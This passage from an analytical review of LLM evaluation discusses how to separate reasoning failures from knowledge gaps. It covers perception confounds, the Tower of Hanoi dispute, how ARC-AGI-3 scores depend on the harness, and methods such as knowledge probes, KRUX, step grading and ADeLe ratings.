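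The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Accepting that roses are flowers because they need water is a mistake under any account, since the conclusion doesn't follow and the solver had everything needed to see that. Failing the card task with D and 7 after solving it with beer and 16 is also a reasoning failure as defined here, because the prompt supplied every fact. But belief bias affects reasoning about familiar content, which most work involves, while the weakness with abstract cards matters only when the material is new. The importance of the second error depends on how often a model will have to reason about things unlike anything in its training.

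### What a knowledge-light score predicts

If reasoning is a general ability, models that do well on knowledge-light tests should also do well in medicine or law, after accounting for differences in knowledge. Researchers have looked for such an ability with factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations between many tests by a few underlying abilities, or factors. Psychologists identified fluid and crystallised intelligence in much the same way.

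*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews several of these studies, including one that covered 29 models from 2023 or earlier and found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, so they overlap but are far from identical. The knowledge-light bAbI tasks belonged to the comprehension factor, as did WikiFact, a test of factual recall. At least among these models, those that did well on a knowledge-light test also tended to do well on factual recall.

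In another study in the review, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark scores. In a mixed group of models, then, scores on nearly any test predict scores on nearly any other fairly well. Poddar and colleagues found, for example, that accuracy on syllogisms closely tracked the rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (a correlation of 0.83 across 12 models). Their models ranged from very small to very large, and a large, well-trained model tends to be better at everything. The correlation is therefore of little use for predicting which of two similar models would make the better legal assistant. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had similar scores on GPQA but very different scores on the Sunday Puzzle.

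After removing the effect of general ability, *AI Cartography* (2026) found that larger models still had a strong advantage on MMLU-Pro but almost none on GPQA or BBH, a collection of difficult tasks. The paper treats this as evidence that size helps knowledge more than reasoning. However, it is doubtful that GPQA should count as a reasoning benchmark, because Thapa and colleagues' classifier labeled few of its biology and health questions as reasoning.

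Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, split a model's performance into what it retrieves at first and what it changes by reasoning further. Further reasoning improved scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry but could lower them in fields that depend more on knowledge. A developer who improves a model's score on abstract puzzles can't assume the gain will carry over to every profession.

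Model B from the earlier two-fact example shows why the forecast is hard even if reasoning is perfectly general. It scores 81% when the prompt supplies the facts. It would score 66% in a field where it knows 90% of the facts and 20% in a field where it knows half. The knowledge-light score is the same in both cases, so a tester would need to measure the model's knowledge of each field to distinguish them.

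Under this formula, B can score at most 81% in any field with problems of the same length. Content effects mean that this limit can be exceeded, because familiar material can make the reasoning steps easier. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 70% on arbitrary rules and 100% on rules about what a visitor must do, so treating 70% as its limit would have led to a wrong forecast.

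## Other causes of failure once background facts are removed

Knowledge-light design can rule out missing background facts as the cause of an error, but the error still may not be a reasoning failure. The model may misread a picture that shows a fact it needs, or the harness may delete the fact before the model needs it. Models have also lost marks because the answer was too long to write out and, in one well-known case, because the puzzle had no solution.

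### Misread pictures

People find ARC's grid puzzles much harder as rows of digits than as coloured pictures. This led Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, to suspect that such puzzles favour human eyesight as much as human reasoning. They gave three sets of visual puzzles to models that accept images. In one condition, the model answered from the images. In the other, it first described each image in words without seeing the rest, then solved the puzzle with the descriptions added. A solver can find the rule only by comparing images, so describing them one at a time shouldn't reveal it.

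| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small ARC-style grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO (drawings that share a concept) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE (objects that make a board light up) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the researchers also gave LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, descriptions written by GPT-4o. LLaVA's score rose to 82.5%, not far below GPT-4o's 93%, so most of LLaVA's deficit came from visual perception.

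The researchers then read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. But they assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong, which hides any reasoning errors that would have followed. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so it solved only seven more puzzles. Apparently it would have failed some of the puzzles it misread even if it had perceived them correctly. The 80% figure also doesn't carry over to the official ARC scores, because these are old models and ARC Prize normally gives models digits.

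In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image-processing network to turn each "before" picture into its "after" picture, with some extra training on the demonstrations of each test puzzle. The network solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1 without using language. The title is a bit stronger than the result supports, because the network still had to infer the rule from the demonstrations, and the score doesn't separate how well it saw the grids from how well it inferred the rule.

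### Counting along an unfamiliar alphabet

Letter-string analogies need almost no background knowledge. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 generally matched or beat university students on analogy problems, including ones like this.

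The letter-string puzzles depend on one very familiar fact, the order of the alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. For example, in an alphabet that begins *g t b m x a*, if *g t b* becomes *g t m*, then *b m x* should become *b m a*. People did almost as well as before, but the GPT models did markedly worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was less general than people's.

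Webb and colleagues replied that finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar list requires counting, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 understood the analogies, since code can locate a letter but the model still has to work out how to use it.

Still, counting may not be the whole explanation. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter that follows a given one in a scrambled alphabet, and their human participants had no computer to help them.

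Whether a test can fairly require counting also depends on what the test is for. A test of general intelligence can, because counting is a core knowledge prior. If the test is used only to support a claim about analogy, trouble with counting is an irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense, like small print in a history exam.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules fit in a short prompt, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 discs and 1,023 for 10.

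Researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the smaller versions, but by about ten discs they almost always failed. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

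Lawsen (2025) raised two objections in a half-joking reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Anthropic's Claude. The first was that the models had hit their output length limits. Some wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution, the models did well.

The output limit can explain failures only on the largest versions. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, while a 13-disc solution needs about 82,000. Lawsen's programming test isn't decisive either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may be reproducing code from its training data.

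A better defence of the models is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve the 7-disc Tower of Hanoi about half the time (0.995¹²⁷ = 0.53), but the 10-disc version less than 1% of the time (0.995¹⁰²³ = 0.006). Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Whether to call this a reasoning failure is partly a matter of taste. A person who made one mistake in a thousand moves would probably get credit for understanding the puzzle, but would be unreliable on a task that requires a thousand correct moves.

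Lawsen's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the benchmark included unsolvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) suggests that test design explains some puzzle failures but not all. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. But on the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight discs when they could work through the moves in stages, so output length wasn't the only problem there.

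Neither objection applies to one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer river crossings of that size in training. If so, the model failed for lack of practice, and stating every rule in the prompt hadn't fully removed the influence of the training data.

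### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 offers better evidence about the fourth premise, because testers have run the same models on the same games with different software around the models. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. In each, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and responds by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

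The games in *ARC-AGI-3* rely only on core knowledge priors. They exclude numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". But the player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way round and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic move, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

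The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

for that level, with a cap on the bonus for beating the baseline. Thinking is free. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish earns nothing. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, since finishing the level after that would earn less than 4%.

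Under this formula, a model can score low either because it got stuck or because it was slow. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first two at human speed and no others scores 20%. So does a model that completes all five but takes about 2.2 times as many actions as the baseline.

A score of 100% is also above the human average. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

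### Three errors in the replays

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By May, two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. That month, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their recorded games and the accompanying written reasoning. Coding agents did the first analysis, and a person checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors, all of which look like reasoning failures.

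The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the painting game, Opus had learned by its sixth action that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never connected the two.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. The designers had made the games playable without outside knowledge, but they couldn't stop models from bringing in knowledge that was irrelevant.

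Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. It kept clicking in the next level, which required pushing and matching shapes.

### What the harness deleted

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in July, at 7.8%, but the result still puzzled OpenAI because the model had already beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at the recordings and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

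OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, in which the software summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it used the same model and games in both runs, so the comparison is fair.

The result casts some doubt on the third error ARC Prize describes. A model that no longer has access to its reasoning from the first level will easily look like one that finished the level without learning the game. But OpenAI examined a later model than ARC Prize did, and a false belief about teleporting is a mistake regardless of how much the model retains.

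### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports scores from two kinds of harness. Its standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward whatever notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for preserving reasoning between actions and compacting long histories. ARC Prize says the two "answer different evaluation questions".

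In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both scores on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort. The table also includes a run with no reasoning effort, taken from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
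| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | | 96.7% |

Astra's weights and the games were the same in both columns. Astra could solve nearly all the games efficiently with the adapter, so the marks it lost in the standard harness aren't evidence that the games were too hard for it to work out.

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already near 100%. The difference would also make sense if Astra was using much of its reasoning in the standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

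The squared formula can make a difference in play look larger than it is. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Repeating a few experiments on each level would be enough to cause that, but the overall score doesn't separate the points Astra lost on levels it finished slowly from those it lost on levels it didn't finish.

This is only partly a memory problem imposed from outside. The standard harness lets a model keep notes, and a model that writes down the right things loses less. Deciding what will matter later takes judgement. But a person playing these games never has to write down a thought to avoid losing it, so the standard harness doesn't closely match the human test.

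The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal gives scores in both harnesses for two leading models of late 2026, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable without naming the harness, but this is so far above Fable's standard score that it presumably comes from the adapter.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
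| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes them. Their scores still differ widely with the standard harness, but it may partly measure how well each model keeps notes.

### Comparisons that mix two changes

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the difference between the models accounts for 55 of the 92 points, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37.

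Another comparison also mixed results from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had measured Sol on the public games in its own harness, while the Opus figure is an official ARC Prize result from the semi-private games.

It isn't clear which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, and Sol's official scores are consistent with that (7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones). But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder, with models expected to score higher on the semi-private ones. Until someone explains the discrepancy, public scores are a poor guide to semi-private scores.

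Chollet accepted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder, but thought this was fine if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. That seems right for buyers, who will use a model with its developer's software anyway, but it doesn't help much in judging which model reasons better.

### Harnesses that supply a method

Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's memory. Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program. The model tests the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan the next moves.

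GPT-5.6 Sol has played the 25 public games in three harnesses:

| Harness | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Keeps reasoning, compacts the history | 38.3% |
| Schema | Tells the model how to investigate and plan | 95.35% |

The last jump is the largest, and memory alone probably doesn't explain it. Schema supplies a procedure, which is a kind of background knowledge that a test can require without stating it. Sol could evidently write and test the programs, but it didn't do so, or didn't do it well enough, until the harness required it. This might count as a reasoning failure, since choosing a method is part of solving a problem, but a more lenient reading is that Sol lacked background knowledge, like the knights-and-knaves solver who had every fact but had never come across proof by cases.

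The 95.35% score also somewhat overstates performance. Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. *Schema* (2026), the accompanying paper, tests only the public games, which anyone can study. NVIDIA's AVO, another harness that organises part of the problem-solving, has a self-reported score of 100% on the same games.

ARC Prize distrusts public scores for this reason. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three games, then tried them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a Duke University harness that lets a model search its history with code, but it stayed at 0% on another. A harness can therefore contain a lot of its designers' knowledge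 about particular kinds of game, and that knowledge doesn't always help with other kinds.

### Is perception the real limit?

*ARC-AGI-3* treats the Duke result as clear evidence that models can read the grids well enough, because the right strategy was enough to win without changing the format. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues instead that perception limits models more than planning does.

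In Banwait's main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game. When it received the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. When it received a picture instead, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Adding a description of the layout and the ability to run code reduced that to 6. The human baseline is about 10. The difference is striking, but it comes from a single attempt at a single level.

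A second experiment is less convincing. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in 6 actions once Banwait explained what each object did and how the game worked. The game mostly tests whether a player can discover these things, so the explanation removed much of the reasoning problem as well as any perception problem.

Later results favour ARC Prize's view, at least for the strongest models. OpenAI says the benchmark gives models only a text version of each frame, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score once it could keep its reasoning. Weaker models may still have trouble reading the grids, and misreading one can lower their score because every wasted action counts against them.

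Two systems in the competition used the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same type of graphics card with the same nine-hour limit. Banwait's system converts each frame into a list of objects and relations before passing it to the model, and scored 16.53 on the hidden games. Frieder's system has the model save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files that remain available when its context fills up, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

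The files may account for some of the 59-point difference, since they do roughly what the Provider Adapter does for Astra. Frieder also compressed the model to run faster and trained a version of it on recordings of earlier play, and attributes the score to many such choices together. Without runs that change one choice at a time, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better memory and how much from better reasoning.

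## Separating knowledge from reasoning in tests that keep their facts

A hospital would learn very little about a model it plans to use from a medical exam with the medical knowledge removed. Tests in law and most of science have the same problem, so testers in these fields usually leave the facts in and try to separate reasoning errors from knowledge gaps afterwards. They can quiz the model on the facts, supply the facts, grade the model's written steps, rate what each question demands, or measure activity inside the network. Testers using different methods sometimes reach opposite conclusions about what models lack. Much of the disagreement arises because a model can store a fact but fail to recall it when it is relevant.

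### Asking for the facts separately

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) wrote 40 questions about clinical reports and paired each with two true-or-false statements, or probes, about the knowledge needed to answer it.

In one question, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The model has to decide whether these details entail, contradict or leave open (the "neutral" label) the claim that this treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The official answer is "contradiction", because metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid when kidneys work this badly. One probe states that the dose is unsafe for this reason, and the other states that it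 is acceptable.

Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 92% on the probes and 25% on the main questions. They averaged 4% on the ten questions that, like the metformin one, require combining several details of a treatment. The models mostly gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, so the errors weren't random. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but cannot reliably use it.

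The main scores are suspiciously low, though. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, but on the questions about judging risk, o3 scored 0% and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored about 26%. If the questions were simply hard to reason about, the strongest models should have done at least as well as random guessing. More likely, they consistently disagreed with the answer key about what the labels mean.

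The key does have problems of this kind. In another question, 40% of wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, with no comparison group, and the task is to judge whether the drug speeds healing. The template for these questions gives "contradiction" as the answer, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. "Neutral" is surely right, since the drug may well work. The metformin answer is debatable too, because a drug can endanger a patient and still lower her blood sugar.

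The probes are also easier than the main questions. The metformin probe mentions the kidneys and the lactic acid, so the model only has to recognise a correct rule that it would have to think of unprompted in the main question.

Separate quizzes are more informative when researchers use them to predict performance on other tasks. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) wrote knowledge questions and reasoning questions for eight areas of laboratory and computational science. They applied item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They used the ability estimates to predict how well models would do as agents on long tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

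Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, and the choice and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%. But the paper's summary attributes the same 41.4% to the underlying language model as a whole, which would include its knowledge. The study also covered only three language models, two of which effectively lacked the necessary knowledge in two of the eight areas. That makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to reasoning alone.

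### Supplying the facts

A tester can also put the facts in the prompt and see how much the score rises. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called KRUX. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, first answers a science question. It then lists every general fact in its written reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question. A weaker model gets this list along with the question.

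The table shows scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for two small open models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added facts | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Facts from its own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained in reasoning, no facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained in reasoning, facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 54.7% |

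Giving two models facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised their scores by 12 and 15 points on GPQA, and by about 9 points each on LabBench, a set of biology tasks. A list drawn from a model's own reasoning made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from the format. DeepSeek-R1's facts also helped more than extra training in reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge is a critical bottleneck.

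Even with the list, Qwen got more than half of the questions wrong. Under this method, these errors count as reasoning failures. Some may not be, because DeepSeek-R1 also makes mistakes and its list may lack a fact the question requires.

The lists can also give away too much. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy that uses a Morpholino, a synthetic molecule that attaches to RNA and makes the cell skip a faulty section (an exon). The solver must pick which of four things is not involved in the therapy: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or the poly-A tail. DeepSeek-R1's nine facts include that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of RNA processing and that adding a poly-A tail is unrelated to exon skipping. A solver who only compares the list with the options can rule out the lariat and antisense, and if the list is right, a guess between R-loops and the poly-A tail succeeds half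 the time. Qwen's own list includes the statement that inducing exon skipping with a Morpholino "does not involve R-loops", which is an answer to the question, right or wrong, more than background knowledge.

Li and colleagues reviewed the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that leaked an answer, so they evidently defined a leak more strictly. As a further check, they mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions on the same subject. Across eight models, the average gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. They take the remaining gain as evidence that the lists supply general knowledge. But any fact that gave away the answer would still be in the mixture, so this check can't rule out leaks. It does show that about a third of the gain disappeared when the models had to pick out the relevant facts themselves.

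The same paper also separates knowledge from reasoning without adding anything to the prompt. Li and colleagues started with SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, and kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with low reasoning effort and right with high effort. A model has the same weights at both settings, so the facts it has stored cannot explain the difference. On the selected questions, GPT-5 scored 12.2 points higher with high effort than with low, compared with 3.0 points higher on the whole collection.

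About 93% of the questions in this selection, called SciReas-Pro, contain numbers, compared with 64% of the whole collection, so the selection probably tests calculation more than scientific reasoning in general. Some questions also pass the filter by luck. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly regardless of its effort, the question will pass a quarter of the time.

### Grading the written steps

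When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can check each step. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* studied small medical models and found that accuracy was more closely related to correct facts than to useful steps in four of five tests. The study gives every answer two grades. GPT-4o splits the answer into steps and looks up the medical claim in each step in a set of textbooks. One grade, the Knowledge Index, is the share of steps that agree with the textbooks.

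In one question, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy, and the solver has to identify the drug and how it works. One version of the model answered carboplatin and wrote that it works by generating free radicals. Carboplatin works by cross-linking DNA, so this step lowers the model's Knowledge Index. Another version, trained with additional reinforcement learning, correctly chose cisplatin.

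The other grade, information gain, measures how far the steps bring a reader closer to the right answer. The reader here is a separate small model, and the measure is its perplexity, or how surprised it is by the correct answer after reading each step. (A perplexity of 1 means no surprise at all.) If perplexity starts at PPL₀ and stands at PPL*ₜ* after *t* steps, the average gain per step is

[(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPL*ₜ*₋₁ − PPL*ₜ*)] ÷ *t* = (PPL₀ − PPL*ₜ*) ÷ *t*

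The intermediate values cancel, so the average depends only on the reader's perplexity at the start, its perplexity at the end and the number of steps in the answer. An argument that lowers perplexity from 5 to 2 in three steps has a gain of 1 per step, and the same argument spread over six steps has a gain of 0.5. The researchers found that training on worked answers cut information gain by 38.9% on average, which they interpret as a loss of reasoning quality. They also found that the training made answers wordier, which would lower the figure even if the reasoning were just as good.

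The evidence that accuracy follows knowledge is also weaker than it looks. The largest contrast was on PubMedQA, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with the Knowledge Index and 0.465 with information gain. For scores averaged over all five tests, the correlation with knowledge was 0.998, about 0.3 higher than with reasoning. The published averages for four trained models reproduce the last two figures, so those figures were probably calculated from only these four models. With so few models, any correlation below about 0.95 could easily be due to chance.

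The Knowledge Index also can't detect omissions. On another question, every medical fact the model wrote down was correct, but it gave the wrong answer, recommending fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, try to catch omissions by listing in advance the facts a good answer should use. Four strong language models listed the facts needed for each MMLU question, and software merged near-duplicates, leaving about 112,000. Another model then grades each written answer on precision (the share of the facts it uses that are correct) and recall (the share of the listed facts it uses).

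For Llama 3 8B, precision was 98.6% in right answers and 81.1% in wrong ones, and recall was 87.0% and 76.0%. Hwang and colleagues also had this model retry questions on which it had misapplied a fact. It got 66.2% of these questions right when the prompt contained all the facts it had misapplied or left out. Missing or mistaken knowledge apparently contributed to many of the original errors, although a second attempt at a four-option question would fix some of them even without the added facts.

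Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite kind of error on a question about nuclear fission. It used all seven listed facts correctly and still chose the wrong option, which is about as clear a reasoning failure as these methods can find. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used only three of the seven facts and chose the right option, so a good answer doesn't need every fact on the list.

The lists are not always reliable. In one mathematics question, water drips out of an upside-down cone 2 cm high and 1 cm in radius at 3 cm³ per minute, and the solver has to find how fast the water level is changing when it is half a centimetre below the top. The list includes the plan for solving the problem, applying the chain rule to volume and height, so a model that receives it also gets help with the reasoning. The list also wrongly gives the rate at which volume changes with height as (π/3)*r*², which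 would be true only if *r* stayed the same as the water fell. Because *r* is always half the water's height, the correct rate is π*r*², and the water level changes at −16/(3π) cm per minute. That answer is one of the options, but a solver who used the list's formula would get −16/π, which is not among them.

All step grading assumes that the written steps produced the answer. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which this was false. A model that has memorized an exam question and its answer can write a sound justification afterwards, which would earn high marks for both knowledge and reasoning. KRUX is less vulnerable to this problem because DeepSeek-R1's facts can help another model whether or not DeepSeek-R1 relied on them.

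### Rating what each question demands

A single error may be impossible to diagnose even when thousands of errors form a pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover other influences on difficulty, which are how unusual the question is (a model may have memorised a common one) and how much material it contains.

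A language model assigns the ratings, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. A puzzle might state how five categories overlap, such as "every A is a B" and "some Bs are Cs", and ask how the first relates to the last. It might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. A story in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowledge might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The full set, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions and nearly 290,000 ratings.

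A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The tester forecasts a model's performance by comparing its abilities with the question's demands. Suppose the earlier question about the mechanic with pesticide poisoning rates 4 for medical knowledge and 2 for logical reasoning (invented numbers). A model with abilities of 3 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning would probably fail for lack of knowledge, and one with abilities of 5 and 1 would probably fail at the reasoning.

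Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, gained most in logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports that the method predicts success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed, because if a model got 80% of the questions right, always predicting success would be 80% accurate.

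The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* presents it as settling a long dispute about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. That probably explains many of the conflicting claims, but it doesn't settle whether the stated demands cause the failures, since the ratings describe what a question appears to need and a model may solve it some other way.

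The scales are also too coarse to explain individual errors about facts. A model with excellent general knowledge of medicine may never have learned the antidote to one poison, and a tester relying on its profile would blame the error on something other than missing knowledge.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of knowledge and reasoning in a model's internal activity. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the numbers produced before the model wrote anything.

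For example, a model that has learned that selenium causes "blind staggers" in livestock could have the answer to the earlier question as soon as it has processed the text. If the question required a long calculation, the model might not have computed the answer by then, and the classifier would not detect it.

This is roughly what happened. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of science facts, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B beat the baseline of always choosing the most common option by 69 points. On MathQA it beat the baseline by only 11. The contrast was less clear on the other two benchmarks, where it won by 22 points on biomedical facts (BioMixQA) and 18 on logic (LogiQA). For Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B, the classifier barely beat the baseline on either reasoning benchmark, MathQA or LogiQA.

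Other internal measures were less useful for separating knowledge from reasoning. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the numbers in each layer were close to zero for 24 benchmarks. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question considerably changed the order of the benchmarks, and the knowledge and reasoning groups did not differ significantly with or without it. In another test, the spread of Qwen's attention over the text fluctuated more before wrong answers, on SciQ as well as on MathQA and LogiQA. This may help to detect errors, but it doesn't show whether an error came from a fact or an inference.

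Wang and colleagues explicitly make no causal claims. They did not test whether altering the internal activity changed the answer, which a causal claim would require. The study compared ordinary benchmark scores across 16 models and found that larger models gained more reliably in knowledge than in reasoning, but it took internal measurements from at most three models, all with 7 or 8 billion weights.

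### Knowing a fact and thinking of it

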